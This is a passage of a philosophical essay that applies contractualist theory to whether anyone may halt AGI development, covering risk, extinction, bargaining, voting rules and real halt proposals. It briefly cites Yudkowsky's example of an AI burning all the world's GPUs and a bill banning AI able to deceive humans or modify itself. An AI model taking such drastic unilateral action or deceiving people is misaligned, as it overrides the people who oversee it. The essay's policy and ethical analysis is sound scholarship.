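The objection about power is the most damaging to Anyone May Halt, and nearly everyone on Earth could make it. Yudkowsky himself thinks that anything that could prevent every other AGI would have to be very powerful. Since the rule is for everyone, we can't assess it by imagining only a careful, well-meaning group using it. It would also permit a halt by an army that wanted to stay ahead or by a company that wanted its competitors gone. Suikkanen points out that contractualists also count the effects of people knowing that a rule is in force, such as the precautions people take. Critch predicts one such effect, that rivals who fear an attack would race harder.

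Secrecy adds to the objection. The encyclopedia discusses a city that must remove hazardous waste. Removing it will release chemicals that damage the lungs of anyone nearby. Officials can warn everybody, and some people will climb the barriers out of curiosity and get hurt, or they can remove the waste in secret, which will hurt fewer people but give them no chance to avoid it. Contractualists favour the warnings. They think everyone has reason to object when officials hide information because they have decided that the public can't handle it. The same objection applies to a halt planned in secret, and to a company that conceals worrying results from its own safety tests. It is somewhat weaker for the halt, because residents who hear about the waste can stay indoors, but a warning about AGI gives most people no way to protect themselves. The group would also be keeping its plan secret because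 developers might stop it, not because it thought the public incompetent.

Authorized Halts Only deals with much of this, but its merits depend on whether anyone can give the authorization. If nobody can, the rule amounts to a ban on halting, and the young person may object that it leaves her to die for the sake of a procedure. Her complaint would be much weaker if a body such as the UN Security Council could decide within weeks.

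The young person and the person who expects no benefit have the most obvious complaints against Building May Continue, but they also have a more modest one, that a similar benefit was available at lower risk. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's view that people can reject a rule allowing a risky practice on this ground. If slower research or specialised medical AI would produce most of the cures, the young person can reject Building May Continue without asking the patient to give up much hope. The developer could use the same argument against a twenty-year halt if a two-year halt would make everyone nearly as safe.

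Rejecting the principle Building May Continue does not by itself establish that anyone may halt development. Under Stark's distinction, the developer might be wrong to continue even if outsiders may not stop her by force.

### Who has to justify themselves

The developer may say that she is doing lawful work with her own equipment and that anyone who wants to interfere must justify it. Contractualists can't accept this as a starting point. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of what the rich owe the poor, someone who appeals to property rights must show that those rights, too, belong to a system no one could reasonably reject. A right to train dangerous systems on one's own chips would need the same defence. Neither building AGI nor halting it has universal consent, and contractualism treats neither as the default.

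Harm that people cause may still differ from harm that merely befalls someone. Contractualists regard torture as worse than a similar injury from lightning because another person brings it about. The patient will die of a disease, whereas the young person would die because of something that people built, which seems to favour a halt. But the group that imposes a halt stops others from providing the patient with a cure. That is worse than merely failing to provide one, just as holding back a lifeguard is worse than staying on the beach.

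Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, the patient has a stronger case for rejecting a halt than the developer does. The principle requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if they can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. The encyclopedia also cites a stricter version by Elizabeth Ashford, which requires even great sacrifices, such as giving away most of one's income, when the harm prevented is much worse. If AGI threatens lives, these principles seem to require the developer to give up a project and its profits, but they don't seem to require the patient to give up their life.

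The developer might answer that her stopping would prevent nothing, because her rivals would carry on. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, argues that the chance of killing someone on a drive to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, but an authority that sets rules for thousands of such drives can see the pattern and should take it into account. Likewise, anyone setting a rule for all developers has to consider the risk they create together, even if each of them adds little to it.

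### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

If development continues, the young person runs a risk of dying, and contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. Ex post contractualists judge a rule by the burdens people will foreseeably bear. Ex ante contractualists judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, so they give a harm less weight the less likely it is. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 and has since moved towards the ex ante one.

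In the encyclopedia's Driving example, Bob lives in a large city and benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving, until a driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills him. Ex post, his death outweighs any inconvenience others would suffer without cars, so he could reject a rule that permits driving. Someone will die this way in any large city, so the ex post view seems to forbid driving altogether, along with most other useful activities. Ex ante, however, Bob faces a tiny risk for large and nearly certain benefits, so he has no good reason to object.

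In the Flying example, the person put at risk gets no benefit. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life, lives under a flight path, and debris from an aeroplane hits him. Endörfer supposes that ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit. He thinks that ex ante contractualists must permit flying, because such a small risk of injury weighs less than what travellers would certainly lose if flying were banned. The encyclopedia gives Jeb's complaint more weight, because he gets nothing in return for even a small risk. It suggests that contractualists answer him with a broader principle that lets people pursue their own aims even when this puts others at slight risk, since Jeb benefits from living in a society that allows this.

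Someone who expects no benefit from AGI is in Jeb's position, but the broader principle offers her much less. Everyone plausibly gains from a general freedom to impose tiny risks. But no one's way of life depends on a general freedom to impose even a 1% chance of killing everybody, and a few uses of that freedom could end every way of life. If the risk from AGI were as small as the risk from falling debris, the answer to Jeb would also work for her.

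Cases of the opposite kind are a problem for the ex ante view. Sophia Reibetanz imagines a hundred labourers about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You alone can remove it, but you will certainly catch pneumonia if you do. If you don't, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, which is equivalent to only a tenth of the burden you would bear by helping. You could therefore reject a rule requiring you to help. Reibetanz thinks this is absurd, because everyone knows that the mine will injure somebody, and not knowing who is no reason to discount that person's complaint. James, who defends the ex ante view, proposes treating the case as an easy rescue, in which each labourer's substantial chance of a terrible injury defeats an appeal to mild illness without multiplying by the exact probability.

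Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines, which Suikkanen recounts. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The safer one saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The riskier one gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Ex post, about a thousand children will die if the riskier vaccine is chosen, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. But ex ante, each child has better prospects with the riskier vaccine, and most people would choose it for their own child. Frick concludes that we may choose it for all of them.

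This reasoning could favour the AGI developer. If AGI offered everyone a large enough improvement in health and wealth, each person might find a small risk of death worthwhile, and then nobody could reasonably reject Building May Continue. But the children all have the same disease, the same chances and the same life ahead, whereas people facing AGI are in different situations. A dying patient has much more to gain from the risk, and much less to lose, than a healthy young person.

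The patient's claim is strongest in another of Frick's cases. Gareth, a miner trapped underground, will almost certainly die unless his employers spend all the available money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on safety, which would lower the other hundred miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and save two of them on average. Ex ante, Gareth's near-certain death outweighs a two-percentage-point difference in risk for anyone else, so the employers should rescue him. But the answer stays the same with a million other miners, when the safety measures would save 20,000 lives on average. Frick accepts that contractualism can't be the whole of morality and that we also have reasons to promote people's well-being.

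Suppose AGI would almost certainly save the patient, but continuing its development would add two percentage points to everyone else's risk of dying. The ex ante view would then support her objection to a halt, even though that added risk across eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths. Few patients are in Gareth's position, however. AGI might arrive after the patient has died, fail to find her a cure, or kill her along with everyone else. If it had only a 2% chance of saving her, her complaint would be no stronger than the young person's, and the young person would have more years to lose.

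Frick's reply to another problem bears on how long a halt could last. Ex ante reasoning seems to justify choosing a few people at random for painful medical experiments, because each of us would probably gain from the research and escape selection. Frick answers that the actions at every stage must be justifiable to each person at that time, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person undergoing it. By this test, the group would have to justify continuing a halt to someone like the citizen who falls ill five years into it, however good it looked to him at the start. A developer with new evidence of danger would likewise have to justify to each person its decision to start a larger training run.

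### Risk as a complaint in itself

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by keeping the ex post perspective but counting complaints about exposure to risk as well as complaints about actual harm. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire. Smith can't complain that Jones shot him, but he can complain that Jones exposed him to a serious risk. In the vaccine case, every child who receives the safer vaccine is certain to be paralyzed. Each child's complaint about facing that certainty, added to the complaint about the paralysis itself, can outweigh the complaint of a child who dies after running a very small risk.

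This view is attractive for AGI because a good outcome does not remove people's grounds for objecting. If developers went ahead at serious risk to everyone, people could still object even if all turned out well. They could also object to a halt that put them under the power of an unaccountable group, even if the group then behaved impeccably.

But Suikkanen leaves open how much weight complaints about risk should have. He says that for any plausible view about when to help many people at the expense of one, there is a version of his theory that matches it. This protects the theory against counterexamples, but it also means that someone unsure whether a halt is permissible can't use the theory to find out, because she would first have to decide how heavily to weigh the risk. James is relaxed about the need for judgement. He argues that the hope of getting a definite answer from cost-benefit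 calculations without moral judgement is largely an illusion too. That may be right, but it does little to help a group that wants to claim that no one could reasonably reject its halt.

The dispute over timing is still open. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) argues that contractualists should reject Frick's view and amend the ex post view instead.

### When everyone dies together

Deaths in traffic happen one at a time, and extinction would kill everyone at once. This makes a surprising difference to ex post contractualism. Endörfer doesn't think that its supporters must worry about every remote possibility. In his view, a harm counts as foreseeable if the probability that at least one person will suffer it is close to one. If ten million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of being hit by debris, the chance that somebody will be hit is

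$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995.$$

So the injury is foreseeable, and the victim's complaint counts in full. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of extinction. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that at least one person will die is 10%, no matter how many people there are. By Endörfer's standard, that death is not foreseeable, and ex post contractualists may discount the complaint against it.

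The loss of a cure could count against a halt. If AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and were otherwise sure to provide cures, there would be a 90% chance that some patient would die because of a halt. Endörfer leaves open how close to one the probability of harm must be for a complaint to count in full, but a contractualist who thought 90% close enough would have to count that patient's complaint in full while discounting the young person's. The theory that threatened to prohibit air travel would then allow a 10% risk of human extinction. Endörfer designed his threshold for routine activities, and this result is probably a good reason not to extend it to extinction. Suikkanen's version does better, since the young person can object to living under a 10% risk whether or not anyone dies.

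Extinction also rules out compensation. Endörfer argues that compensation makes ex post contractualism far less restrictive than it first seems. If Jeb loses an arm to debris and $500,000 would compensate him fully, he can't reasonably reject a rule that permits flying and guarantees him the money. The ex ante view does worse here. Before the accident, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents to Jeb if he is risk-neutral, so he has no reason to prefer the guarantee to 50 cents paid in advance, or to reject a scheme that pays everyone a dollar and gives the injured nothing more. Endörfer calls this result callous.

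After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer who wanted to compensate people for the risk would have to pay them in advance, for instance by giving everyone alive a share in the company's profits. Endörfer thinks payment in advance is not enough for Jeb's injury, and he gives death as an example of a harm that no payment can make up for.

By contrast, most people would survive a halt. The group or its supporters could compensate the developer for her lost income and her investors for their losses. Her complaint would then be mainly that she was forced to stop. They could also pay for conventional medical research and for the patient's care, which would improve the patient's prospects a little. But if the patient died because she lacked a cure that AGI would have found, they could not compensate her either.

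In that case, one person's death has to be weighed against another's. Contractualists who want to take numbers into account without adding complaints together often use a tie-breaking argument. A lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another. The single swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and any of the other four can then object that tossing a coin would treat her as if she weren't there. Endörfer uses the argument to justify letting ambulances speed if this kills one person and saves two. If AGI were nearly certain to cause extinction, the same argument would support a halt, since without one everyone, including the patient, would almost certainly die. Michael Otsuka and others have criticised the argument, and it works only when the harms are comparable. It doesn't show how to compare one certain death with a 10% chance that everyone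 dies.

### Numbers, humanity and people not yet born

A utilitarian can say that extinction is far worse than a single death because eight billion people would die. The individualist restriction prevents contractualists from saying this. It also means that millions of people who hope AGI will make life a little more convenient cannot combine their hopes to outweigh one person's serious risk of death.

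Derek Parfit thought the restriction went too far. In one of his cases, we can either let a woman he calls Blue live to 70 instead of 30, or let Blue and any number of other people live to 35 instead of 30. The restriction implies that we should give Blue the 40 extra years even if a million others would each have gained five, which Parfit thought clearly false. A patient whom AGI would cure is rather like Blue, and anyone who agrees with Parfit will doubt that she could reasonably reject a halt that gave enough other people slightly better prospects.

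The same dispute arose over restrictions on whole populations during public health emergencies. Some philosophers proposed using contractualism instead of cost-benefit analysis to weigh the deaths that lockdowns prevent against the harm they do. Bognar argues against this proposal in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*.

Scanlon also excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejection. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would mean the loss of rational life and civilization, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would involve psychological traumas. She argues that only the last two are admissible from a contractualist perspective.

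Her view does not excuse a developer who endangers everyone alive, because a violent extinction would involve both of the harms she admits. It matters more for people who would accept a halt that required great sacrifices to avoid a tiny risk, because extinction would cut off an immense future. They can't use that argument to answer the patient. They may still have a limited reply, because Scanlon allows impersonal value to strengthen a personal complaint, and James mentions Scanlon's example of damage to the environment. A young woman who hopes to contribute to a science or a tradition that will outlast her could say that extinction would make her own efforts pointless. Her complaint would be about her own life, though it would be stronger because of the value of what she hoped to continue.

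Contractualists can usually include future people. If a power plant is going to leak radiation in two hundred years, we can sensibly ask whether the people living nearby then could reasonably reject a rule that allowed it. Finneron-Burns argues in her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, that differences between generations are no reason to leave future people out. Extinction is a harder case because it would leave no future people to complain.

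Counting only people who will exist could create an odd imbalance in favor of continuing development. If a halt succeeds, some future people will suffer from diseases that AGI might have cured, but if development continues and causes extinction, nobody will be born to complain of it. However, a worldwide halt would probably change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born long afterwards would owe their existence to it. Parfit raised this puzzle with the example of Mary, who for her own convenience has a child in winter, when it will suffer serious ailments, instead of a different and healthier child in summer. The winter child can hardly complain, since he would otherwise not exist. If that is right, the people born long after a halt can hardly complain of it either. Rahul Kumar and others try to show that the winter child can complain of disrespect, and if they succeed,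 the imbalance returns.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and to Frick, who reached a similar conclusion, by arguing that contractualists need not ignore people who might have existed. Parfit's alternative was to let living people object on impartial grounds, such as the well-being of whoever lives in the future. Either change would strengthen the case against Building May Continue. Under Parfit's proposal, however, impartial reasons might also count against a permanent halt if AGI would have made future lives much better. The encyclopedia also raises the question of whether admitting impartial reasons would abandon the spirit of contractualism, since the result might be hard to distinguish from choosing the rules with the best consequences.

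### Whether every rule fails

Thomas Nagel raised the more basic worry that there may be no principle of aid to the poor that everyone must accept. Any principle will either require too much from the point of view of the rich or do too little from the point of view of people in desperate need. If what people can reasonably reject depends partly on their own perspective, each principle will be one that someone can reasonably reject.

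If development stops, the patient must give up her last hope of a cure so that others will be safer. If it continues, the young person must risk sixty years of life so that a stranger might be cured. Each might say that no decent rule could require this of her.

The greater burden principle provides a partial answer. A complaint defeats a rule only if it is stronger than the complaints against the alternatives, so when every rule has a serious cost, the one with the least serious objection should survive. Even then, Nagel's deadlock arises only if people may reasonably give their own burdens extra weight, or if the burdens are too close to rank.

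A fourth rule, which might be better than the three above, would permit an unauthorized halt only in an emergency, when there is strong evidence of danger that outsiders could check and no authorized body can act in time. The group imposing the halt must use as little force as possible, announce what it has done, compensate those who lose income, and hand the decision to an authorized body as soon as one can take it. The developer could object only weakly to a few months' delay. People subject to the group's power would have to trust it to give up that power, which is a real objection but much weaker than the one they had to Anyone May Halt. The young person might want longer protection, but she could ask the authorized body for it. Some patients would die during those months, and they would have the most serious complaint.

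If extinction were close to certain, the patient would have nothing to gain from development either, and it is hard to see who could reasonably reject the emergency rule. The patient could reasonably reject any halt if the danger were negligible. Nagel's worry seems mistaken at both extremes.

In between, disagreement about the risk can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the young person puts the risk of extinction at 30% and the developer puts it at 0.1%, and both have studied the evidence carefully. The developer rejects a halt because she thinks patients would die to avoid a tiny risk, while the young person rejects further development because she thinks it has a 30% chance of killing her. Neither gives her own interests extra weight, and each would withdraw her objection if she accepted the other's estimate. The greater burden principle can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about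 how large the burdens are. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what people know. That might give the question a definite answer, but neither of them is in a position to know it.

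## Specifying the parties, their knowledge and the question put to them

Someone who says that humanity would have agreed to a halt must specify six things before the claim can be true or false: who counts as humanity, what those people know, how well they reason, which values they keep, what rule turns their separate views into an agreement, and what halt they are offered. The dispute between the young person and the developer over the size of the risk concerns only what people know, and the other five choices are no more obvious.

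### Who counts

The natural choice of parties is everyone alive, which includes more than two billion children. A two-year-old has no view about AGI, so a theorist must leave her out, let her parents answer for her, or imagine her as an adult. The kind of adult she becomes will depend partly on whether the world builds AGI.

People who are not yet born are a harder case. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, discusses them in relation to genetic changes that later generations will inherit. He accepts that we can sensibly ask what an unconscious patient would consent to when we know her values or can guess them from the culture we share. But we can't predict the culture or technology of people born generations from now, or how today's moral debates will turn out. Nor, he argues, can we presume they would want goods that are useful whatever one's aims,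 such as intelligence, because for any such good we can imagine someone whose values would lead him to refuse it. Someone who needs to forget something, for instance, might not want a strong memory. We can still act in a future person's best interests, but then we are no longer relying on that person's consent to justify what we do.

Survival seems safer to presume than a good memory, so this objection is weak against a halt that is certain to prevent extinction. It is stronger when the danger is uncertain, because we would need to know how much risk future people would accept for AGI's possible benefits. People who grow up with AGI might see life without it as we see surgery without anaesthetics, while people who grow up after a century-long halt might find the idea of building it monstrous. Each generation would then approve of the choice that formed it, so its approval would not help anyone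 decide whether to halt.

Gunderson proposes protecting later people's ability to reflect and act morally, whatever they turn out to value. This resembles Soares's wish to leave room for moral growth, and it does not depend on any claim about what anyone would have agreed to.

### What they know, how they reason and what they value

Parties who knew everything would know whether AGI was going to kill them. If it was, nearly all of them would accept a halt, and if it wasn't, few would accept a long one. Full knowledge gives a definite answer, but only by telling the parties the disputed fact. If they know only what people knew on the day of the halt, they will keep disagreeing, as the young person and the developer do. A theorist could reasonably choose something in between, such as parties who have read all the public evidence and discussed it for a month, but it would also be reasonable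 to give them a year, or to let them read the companies' unpublished safety tests.

Making the parties reason better can remove the concerns their agreement was supposed to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of perfectly rational and informed parties who turn out to have no religious beliefs and so take no interest in religious freedom. Their agreement would be little use to a society in which many people are religious. Similarly, some people oppose AGI because they think only God should create minds. Correcting this belief would remove their objection, but a theorist who leaves it alone has to explain why she corrects other beliefs she considers mistaken.

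Theorists also disagree about whether the parties should have moral motives. Some make them purely self-interested, so that the agreement will hold even among knaves. Others object that self-interested parties will settle for clumsy arrangements that people who trust one another would find silly. Real people include both sorts. Self-interested parties to a halt would expect everyone to cheat, so they would demand inspectors in every data centre, and they might not care what happened after they died. More trusting parties might accept a pause with light monitoring and give weight to later generations.

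### What halt they are offered

Parties tend to agree less as the question becomes more specific. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared life under government with life under anarchy, and almost any government is better than anarchy, including one that funds the arts. But according to the encyclopedia, parties choosing between a government that funds the arts and one that doesn't might well disagree. Likewise, nearly everyone would prefer some halt to certain extinction, but the halts people have proposed differ a great deal.

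*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) prints in full the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on its development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The signatories did not have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition, how many scientists make a consensus, or which countries' publics must approve. This may help explain how Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign.

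The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far more detailed. It bans any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval for runs above $10^{22}$. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much. The treaty also restricts research towards more capable general AI and bars anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A council whose first members are the United States and China governs the agreement, and its members may act against countries that never joined. The halt could last for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success in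 solving alignment problems, but not public approval.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it is meant to stop progress earlier, before there is AGI that can automate AI research. It warns that once such systems exist, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. The proposed halt therefore changes with time, and someone who would have accepted the 2025 version might refuse a later one.

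The third proposal is a bill before the US Congress, and its definition of superintelligence seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar released in early September 2026, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the bill would forbid AGI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the definition in the bill, unveiled on 23 September, covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. A person who wants AGI but fears superintelligence might support the second version and oppose the first.

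The bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these traits the ability to deceive humans and the ability to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which criticizes the bill, quotes another, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and notes that the sponsors say current models can automate such research. If so, the ban would cover AI that people already use, and someone who would vote to ban superintelligence might not vote to ban a model she works with every day.

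Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity. But only Americans elect the Congress that would pass the bill. The bill directs the US government to seek international agreements but does not wait for them.

If one actor planned a halt in secret, nobody else could read its terms beforehand. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that burns all the graphics processors in the world, as a rough guide to how much power a halt would take and not as a plan. Anyone who claims that people would have agreed to such an act has to specify the details of what they would have agreed to.

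| | What it forbids | Who runs it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Left open | When scientists agree it is safe and the public approves |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, big unmonitored chip clusters and some research | A council led by the US and China | When the risks are under control, possibly after decades |
| 2026 bill | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits, plus a pause on other advanced AI | A new US department | Never for superintelligence; when rules exist for the rest |
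| One actor's halt | Whatever the actor can prevent | The actor | When the actor chooses or loses control |

If the group asks whether people would have accepted twenty years without AGI, the question should also mention the method and what could foreseeably go wrong. People who would welcome those twenty years might not accept having one company disable chips in every country to achieve them.

### One answer or several

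Rawls gets a single answer by removing the differences between the parties, which he called a "normalization of interests" and thought common to social contract theories. But the parties' choice still depends on their attitude to risk. The economist John Harsanyi also placed the parties behind a veil, supposed that each would think herself equally likely to turn out to be anyone, and concluded that they would choose the highest average welfare instead of Rawls's more cautious principles. The veil supplies neither an attitude to risk nor a probability of extinction, so a single answer about an AGI halt would depend heavily on numbers and attitudes the theorist chose.

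Gaus thinks this removes the disagreement that made an agreement necessary. In his view, realistic parties can only narrow the choice to a set of eligible arrangements, which are those that everyone prefers to no arrangement at all.

Suppose the parties can choose a halt of six months, five years or twenty years, or no halt. The young person prefers twenty years, then five years, then six months, then no halt. The developer likes six months best, because her rivals would have to stop too. She would accept five years, but would rather have no halt than twenty years. Six months and five years are both eligible, and nothing these two people agree on favours one over the other. Now add a patient who expects to live for two years. She would accept six months to make her cure safer, but she would die before a five-year halt ended, so only the six-month halt remains eligible. A patient with a few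 weeks to live would probably prefer no halt, and adding her would then leave no eligible halt.

If the group had imposed the five-year halt on the first two people, it could truthfully tell each of them that she would have preferred it to no halt. It could not say that they would have chosen it, because the developer would have insisted on a six-month halt. The weaker claim still has some value, since neither of them could complain that the halt left her worse off by her own standards.

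Gaus relies on social evolution to select one arrangement from the eligible set, as people try out rules and adopt the ones that others follow. A worldwide halt gives them no chance to experiment, so whoever acted first would make the choice. Brian Kogelmann argues that, under reasonable assumptions about the parties' preferences, combining their rankings is enough to produce one answer. But he was writing about social contracts in general, and it is an open question whether people's preferences about AGI satisfy those assumptions.

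Removing differences between the parties could also make their answer worse. Philosophers such as Ryan Muldoon think that varied parties may discover better arrangements than identical ones, because each notices different things. For example, a doctor, a chip engineer and a diplomat might together design a halt that spares medical AI and that inspectors can verify, which identical parties might never think of.

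### Bargaining and voting

Perhaps the parties could bargain over the eligible halts. The best-known bargaining theory, by the mathematician John Nash, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measuring each side's gain against what it would get without an agreement.

Suppose the young person and the developer bargain over a halt of $t$ years, from zero to twenty. Each year is worth one point to the young person and costs the developer one point out of an initial twenty. An agreement would include common safety rules, so the developer may gain from it even if it includes some halt. If the young person would get $d_Y$ points without an agreement and the developer would get $d_D$, Nash's solution maximises

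$$(t - d_Y)(20 - t - d_D), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = 10 + \frac{d_Y - d_D}{2}.$$

If failure to agree leads to a race that is worth nothing to either, they settle on ten years. If failure leaves the developer to build undisturbed, which is worth 12 points to her and nothing to the young person, they settle on four. If failure leads an outside group to shut down development for a long time, which is worth 12 points to the young person and nothing to the developer, they settle on sixteen.

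The parties to an AGI halt disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. The young person predicts a dangerous race and calculates that the rational bargain is ten years, while the developer predicts steady progress and calculates four years. They may therefore fail to agree on the halt even if they both accept Nash's theory.

A further problem with the sixteen-year result is that the young person does better only because of the outside group's threat. Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for this reason, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness. A group cannot justify imposing a halt by citing a bargain that people would have struck only because the group could impose a halt. Nash's solution also has a main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives the same three answers in this simple case but different ones in others. Theorists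 still dispute the assumptions behind both.

Voting rules don't require a point of disagreement, but the choice of rule can be just as decisive. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options a society consents to, based on each person's approvals and ranking of the options. The simplest rule accepts every option approved by at least a fixed share of people. They note that some decisions may call for 90% approval, while 40% may be enough for others.

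They also consider a rule that protects minorities. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and prefer enough of the other options to it. The smaller the group, the more options it must prefer. A group $S$ out of $n$ people must prefer more than a fraction $1 - |S|/n$ of all the options.

Suppose the options are no halt, a short pause, a conditional moratorium and a permanent ban. Seventy per cent of people approve of the ban, while the other 30% disapprove and rank it last. The ban passes a majority vote but fails a 90% threshold. Under the protective rule, the 30% can block the ban if they prefer more than 70% of the options to it, and they can because they prefer three-quarters of them. A minority of 20% with the same ranking would need to prefer more than 80% of the options, so it could not block the ban. If someone split the short pause into seven versions of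 different lengths, there would be ten options, and the same 20% would prefer nine-tenths of them to the ban. They could then block it, so humanity would no longer count as consenting to the ban under this rule, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

Dong and colleagues favour a compromise in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of it. That may be a good rule for a society to adopt in advance, but if people never adopted any rule, we cannot say they consented under this one rather than another.

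### Whether better versions of people can answer for them

Much of this disagreement might disappear if the parties were wiser, but it can be a mistake to infer what people should do from what improved versions of them would do. Philosophers call one form of this mistake the conditional fallacy. Michael Smith illustrates the mistake with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he would hit his opponent with his racket if he approached him. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but the actual player should leave the court.

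Perfectly reasonable parties might see no need for a halt in their own world, because they would not race one another to build AGI. Real companies and governments do race, so they might still need one.

According to the encyclopedia, Suikkanen raised this objection in 2014 against Nicholas Southwood, whose version of contractualism relies on what ideal deliberators would agree to. Southwood replied in 2019 with an advice model, on which we should treat the ideal deliberators as advisers who tell us what to do given what we are actually like, including our faults. They could recommend a halt because they know that we would race without one. They would also have to take into account that whoever imposed a halt might make mistakes or refuse to give up power.

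The advice model answers the conditional fallacy, but the theorist still has to describe the advisers. They might be fully informed versions of real people. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubt that such people are possible. They were criticising theories that equate a person's good with what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. To compare the lives open to her, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. Someone who has lived in many cultures can't also know what it is like to have known only life on an Amish farm. Sobel considers having her live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubts that anyone could remember all the lives at once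 and still appreciate each as she did when she lived it.

Rosati adds that a person's character affects what she can understand and appreciate. Giving her every experience might change her so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept her judgement. Sobel similarly worries that a fully informed self might think of returning to her ordinary condition much as we think of severe brain damage, and conclude that she would rather be dead. An adviser who thought so little of ordinary human lives might be too willing to gamble with them when advising on a halt.

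These objections are weaker when AGI is certain to kill everyone, because nobody needs to live a thousand lives to know that she would rather survive. They are stronger when the choice is partly between kinds of life, such as a world in which machines do most of the work and one in which people still do. Someone who grew up in either world would probably value what she had learned to value there, and it is doubtful that anyone could judge between them from outside.

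### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known attempt in AI safety to specify what humanity would want. He proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, not as a way to justify a halt. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that people would share under those conditions.

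Yudkowsky didn't assume that people would share all their extrapolated wishes. He also thought one person's extrapolated wishes could fail to give a clear answer in two ways: "spread", when the extrapolation could go in many directions, and "muddle", when the person's wishes conflict with one another. A wish is coherent when many people strongly share it, their extrapolations are clear on the point, and there is no strong opposition to it. Where wishes don't cohere, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. Yudkowsky later added that if wishes cohered nowhere, the designers had probably chosen a bad way of extrapolating and should think again.

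He also wanted the AI to require much less agreement from humanity's future selves to stop us from doing something we would regret than to take a specific positive step on their behalf. A defender of a halt could say that it is a clear case of stopping people from doing something they would regret. But destroying chips all over the world is also a drastic positive step, and a developer could say that it needs the higher level of agreement. Whether the halt passes depends on which description we use.

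If people's extrapolated wishes about AGI didn't cohere, the AI would take no action on AGI. That is sensible for an AI that can cause great harm by acting on a false consensus. It doesn't help a group that has to decide whether to halt development, because doing nothing lets development continue, and people's extrapolated wishes wouldn't cohere on that either. The group also couldn't run the procedure, because extrapolating the wishes of eight billion people would take something like a superintelligence, which the halt is meant to prevent anyone from building.

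Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, criticises the wider view that a person should value whatever some idealized version of her would value in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He thinks this view is indeterminate, because there are many ways to idealize a person and they may lead to different values. Even reading the same arguments in a different order might change the result. It would be circular to define the right procedure as the one she would choose after idealization, because we would already need a procedure to find out which one she would choose. He also worries that the view makes people too passive, as if they only had to discover their values and never had to decide what to stand for.

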